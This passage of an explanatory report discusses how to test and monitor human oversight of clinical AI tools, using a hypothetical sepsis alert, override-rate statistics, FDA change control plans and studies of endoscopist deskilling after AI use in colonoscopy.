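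It could also include shadow deployment, in which a system runs alongside normal care without influencing it. This can reveal mistakes that never appeared in the test data, but if clinicians do not see the outputs, it does not show whether they would catch those mistakes. The paper is not guidance and does not commit FDA to this approach.

### Checklists or tests for human oversight

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human oversight, but regulators have not settled how to check that this oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer is adequately trained and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could test whether people detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and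 override bad decisions correctly.

Checklists are inexpensive and familiar to auditors, but an organisation can satisfy every item without making oversight effective. The blood pressure pump would satisfy the item about a stop button, even though the nurse could not make the patient safe in time. Adding items would not necessarily help, because Langer and colleagues see no natural limit to how many requirements a checklist could contain or how detailed they could be.

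Tests provide direct evidence, but they need time, money and people who know how to run behavioural studies. This burden would be greatest for small companies. A result from one hospital may not apply to another, and nobody has established how often to repeat a test after software updates or staff changes. Langer and colleagues also point out that some requirements have no agreed correct answer. For example, people define fairness in several ways, and a system cannot satisfy all of them at once.

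Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with tests, for example by adding a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. This would save money, but it would miss the problem with the pump, whose checklist result is clear but misleading. It might be better to use inspection for facts about the product, such as whether the stop control exists and works from every device, and tests for what people can do. An auditor can see that an override button is on the screen, but needs a test to find out whether a nurse will use it correctly during an emergency.

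Their paper presents an argument but no new experiment, so it does not show that tested systems cause less harm than systems that only pass a checklist. It does identify a serious problem with vague standards, which let a company defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. Defining success before the test, as FDA recommends, makes that harder.

A company also has to decide what effective oversight means. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe three increasingly demanding levels:

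- **Handover:** a person takes over safely when the system fails. The fallback task in the sepsis test examines this.
- **Error detection:** a person recognises wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. The false alerts and missed cases examine this.
- **Synergy:** the person rejects wrong outputs and accepts right ones, to the point where the two together can do better than either alone. A reader study can examine this if it also measures the AI alone.

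Error detection is a reasonable minimum, provided that the company also counts the correct alerts that users reject. Otherwise, it could meet the standard by making nurses distrust every alert. Handover alone would be too low a standard for the sepsis alert, because the system can miss a patient while appearing to work normally. If regulators required the highest level, many useful products would not meet it, since people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone in Vaccaro's analysis.

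## Monitoring use after release

The final test lasts only a few hours, so it can't show habits that take months to form. To find out how nurses treat the sepsis alert after a year of ordinary shifts, the company has to rely on records of real use, which are easy to misread.

### What to log

| Item | Example for the sepsis alert | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Output shown | The message and readings as they appeared on the phone | A cut-off message may explain an error |
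| Model version | Version 2.1, with its alert threshold | The same response can be right under one version and wrong under the next |
| User's decision | "Examined: sepsis not suspected", with any later change | Separates rejection after an examination from dismissal without one |
| Time taken | Sent 04:00, opened 04:02, answered 04:11 | An answer after two seconds suggests that the nurse did not look at the readings |
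| Reason | "Already treated for sepsis" | Such an alert was unnecessary but may have been correct |
| Later outcome | The diagnosis that independent clinicians agreed on | Shows whether the decision was right |

The log should also include the scores of patients who never had an alert. Otherwise nobody can study the 12 patients with sepsis whom the system misses.

### Why an override rate is ambiguous

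Published override rates vary widely, and even a precise rate is weak evidence of how well users decide. Of the 189 sepsis alerts, 141 are false. Ideal users would examine the patients and reject exactly those 141, an override rate of 75%. Users who rejected 30 true alerts and 111 false ones would have the same rate.

| | Ideal users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts rejected | 0 of 48 | 30 of 48 |
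| False alerts rejected | 141 of 141 | 111 of 141 |
| Override rate | 75% | 75% |
| Under-reliance (true alerts rejected) | 0% | 63% |
| Over-reliance (false alerts accepted) | 0% | 21% |

The second group has dismissed alerts for 30 patients with sepsis. Dismissing 141 alerts at random would have included about 36 such patients, so these users are barely better than chance.

The override rate combines two unknown quantities in one number:

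override rate = share of alerts that are true × share of true alerts rejected + share of alerts that are false × share of false alerts rejected

Many pairs of values give the same total. If the company knows how many alerts are false, it can at least calculate a minimum:

true alerts rejected ≥ all alerts rejected − all false alerts

For both groups in the table, the minimum number of true alerts rejected is 141 − 141 = 0, so the override rate doesn't reveal a problem. A rate above 75% would prove that users were rejecting some true alerts, but a rate of 75% or below can't show whether they were.

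### Sampling when outcomes are unknown

To calculate under-reliance and over-reliance, the company has to know which alerts were true. The diagnosis in the patient's record is an unreliable guide because the nurse's response to the alert can affect it. If she rejects an alert, the patient may have fewer blood tests, so sepsis can go unrecorded and the rejection looks correct. If she accepts a true alert, early antibiotics may stop the infection before it meets the definition of sepsis, so the alert looks false. Independent clinicians should therefore review a sample of records without seeing whether the nurse accepted or rejected the alert.

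Suppose a larger hospital has ten times the numbers above, with 1,410 rejected alerts and 480 accepted ones. Reviewers check 100 of each at random and find that 21 of the rejected alerts and 38 of the accepted ones were for patients who had sepsis.

true alerts rejected ≈ 0.21 × 1,410 ≈ 296

true alerts accepted ≈ 0.38 × 480 ≈ 182

under-reliance ≈ 296 ÷ (296 + 182) ≈ 62%

The reviewers have to scale each sample up separately. Pooling the 200 records would give a misleading 36% (21 ÷ 59), because the pooled sample contains too many accepted alerts.

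The 21% estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 30%, or about 200 to 420 dismissed patients with sepsis. It is still precise enough to distinguish these users from ideal ones, whose 100 rejected alerts would include no sepsis. Even a review of 15 rejected alerts would have a 97% chance of finding at least one dismissed patient with sepsis.

Patients without an alert are harder to sample because only about 1.5% of them have sepsis, so 100 random records would contain one or two cases. A more efficient method is to search for patients who later received treatment for sepsis, moved to intensive care or died, and to add a small random sample in case the search misses some cases.

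### Who reviews the log and what triggers action

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers that work at different speeds. In their medical examples, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient, a developer watches for declining performance across many cases and retrains the model, and a compliance officer can demand retraining based on patient reports. They stress that organisations have to assign these roles explicitly and give people time to carry them out.

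For the sepsis alert, the nurse in charge would handle unanswered alerts during the shift. A hospital safety lead would organise the monthly record review, and the company would compare hospitals and model versions. Because the hospital holds the diagnoses and the company holds the model, their contract should specify what information each sends the other.

The company should decide before release what will trigger an investigation. Suppose it accepts that 5% of rejected alerts will turn out to be true. At that rate, a sample of 100 rejected alerts would contain ten or more true ones less than 3% of the time, so ten is a reasonable trigger for examining the whole design. Other triggers could be a positive predictive value below the one shown on the screen, or a ward where nurses answer faster each month and examine fewer patients. The hospital should investigate any serious harm individually,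 without waiting for a statistical signal.

### What an update does to users' habits

Nurses who work with an AI system for a year learn roughly how often it is right and which patients it tends to get wrong, but an update can make that knowledge obsolete.

In an invented example, 30 of the ward's 60 patients with sepsis have pneumonia and the other 30 have had surgery. The old version of the system catches 28 of the pneumonia patients and 20 of the surgical patients. Nurses have learned to watch surgical patients themselves and find five of the ten it misses, but they no longer look for sepsis in pneumonia patients who have no alert. Together, the nurses and the system find 53 of the 60.

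The new version catches 24 of the pneumonia patients and 28 of the surgical patients, so its sensitivity rises from 80% to 87%. If the nurses keep their old habits, they find one of the two surgical patients it misses and none of the six pneumonia patients. The total number of patients found is still 53 despite the better model, and four more pneumonia patients go unnoticed than before. If the nurses moved their extra attention to pneumonia patients and found half of those the model missed, the total would rise to 55.

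An update can also change what a given override rate means. In the earlier example of an update that raises specificity to 95%, only 47 of 95 alerts are false. If nurses still rejected 75% of alerts, they would reject 71, including at least 24 of the 48 true ones, and a manager who watched only the override rate would see no change.

The Dresden team advises telling users about changes, according to a summary by EKFZ for Digital Health. This advice is useful only if the message is specific. "Improved accuracy" does not help users adjust, but a nurse who reads "This version misses more sepsis in patients with pneumonia" knows which patients to watch.

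### What FDA's change control plans allow

A significant change to a device can require a new marketing submission, which is less practical for a model that its developer retrains twice a year than for a pump. Under FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a manufacturer can instead include a plan for future changes in its original submission. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. The guidance is non-binding and applies to all three of FDA's main routes to market for devices.

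A short account in the National Law Review lists the parts of a plan:

- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol for developing, validating and releasing them, which covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures;
- an assessment of how the modifications could affect safety and effectiveness.

Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that FDA's guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission. FDA wants the labelling to warn users that updates may change the device's performance, inputs or use, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*.

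The sepsis company's plan might allow retraining every six months, as long as overall sensitivity stays at least 80% and specificity at least 85%. The update in the pneumonia example could meet both conditions, so the plan should also set limits for important patient groups and state how the company will check that users have adapted.

### When to test with users again

Even with permission to skip a submission, the company should repeat the user test if the right response to an output has changed, or if the system's errors have moved to cases that users no longer check. The permission is not evidence that users can cope with the change. The screen may look the same, as with the endoscopy software that became better at finding lesions.

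| Change | New user test? |
|---|---|
| A software fix that leaves every output the same | No |
| Retraining that leaves the rate and pattern of errors much the same | No, but watch the log after release |
| Specificity rises, so that half of all alerts are true instead of a quarter | Yes, with a mixture of true and false alerts |
| More missed sepsis in pneumonia patients | Yes, including pneumonia patients without an alert |
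| New wording, controls, users or type of patient | Yes, for every critical task affected; also check that the plan covers the change |

These are suggestions for applying general usability engineering principles, and a company would need to set its own thresholds. The participants should include people who have used the old version for months, because beginners lack the habits that the update could turn into errors. The company can also release the new version on one ward and review a sample of rejected alerts there before it updates the other wards.

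### Evidence that doctors lose skill

Users can also get worse at working without the system. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The examination date then determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

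The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The design cannot show that AI caused the fall, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The reason for referral was unknown for 37% of patients, so the two groups may have differed in ways the adjustment could not capture. The centre with the highest initial rate had the largest fall, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency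 of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Detection with AI in the second period was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% that doctors had achieved without it. That difference could be due to chance, but one would expect it if something about the patients or the workload had lowered detection on all days. The number of advanced adenomas, the ones that matter most for cancer, found per examination hardly changed.

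Even if AI did cause the fall, "loss of skill" may be the wrong name for it. Doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated and less focused without the AI, which would be a loss of attention. In a published letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue instead that when a tool reliably does a task, people practise it less and turn their attention to other tasks. They say this becomes unsafe only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the tool fails. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating.

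### Later studies of colonoscopy

Two later studies found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms, and compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived continued to improve without it, and the others did not change significantly. However, doctors can improve with three years' practice, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

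*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 examinations that thirteen doctors in Norway performed before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was taken away. The figures show how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
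|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, though, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may have relied on it too little to be harmed by its removal.

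The Polish and Norwegian results do not contradict each other. Budzyń's doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas Pedersen's had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, it is less of a concern for a hospital that abandons a system than for one whose system fails on a ward that uses it every day.

Trainees face a different danger, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls "never-skilling". They may fail to develop an ability because AI does the work through which they would have learned it. The little evidence so far does not suggest that this happens. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, but they studied only six.

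### Keeping skills

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Another letter, published beside theirs, adds structured checks of trainees' competence. None of these measures has strong evidence yet. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that no established solution exists.

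The hospital with the sepsis alert should measure how well nurses recognise sepsis before it installs the system, because it cannot recover that baseline afterwards. Live monitoring would be slow because the hospital would need about 290 septic patients in each period, or about 4,800 admissions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share that nurses recognise unaided. With recorded cases, 30 nurses could each assess ten septic patients, mixed with patients without sepsis, which would give 300 decisions on septic patients. The hospital would need somewhat more than that, since one nurse's answers tend to resemble each other.

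Switching the alert off on a real ward would also give nurses practice, but patients would lose whatever protection it gives. It would be safer to send alerts to a second nurse, who steps in if the ward nurse has not examined the patient within a set time. This still delays some examinations, so clinicians would have to agree that the delay is acceptable.

Nurses whose unaided recognition has fallen need retraining on the kinds of case they missed, followed by another check. New nurses should learn to assess patients without the alert before they start using it. Both groups should rehearse a system failure, including noticing that no alerts are arriving.
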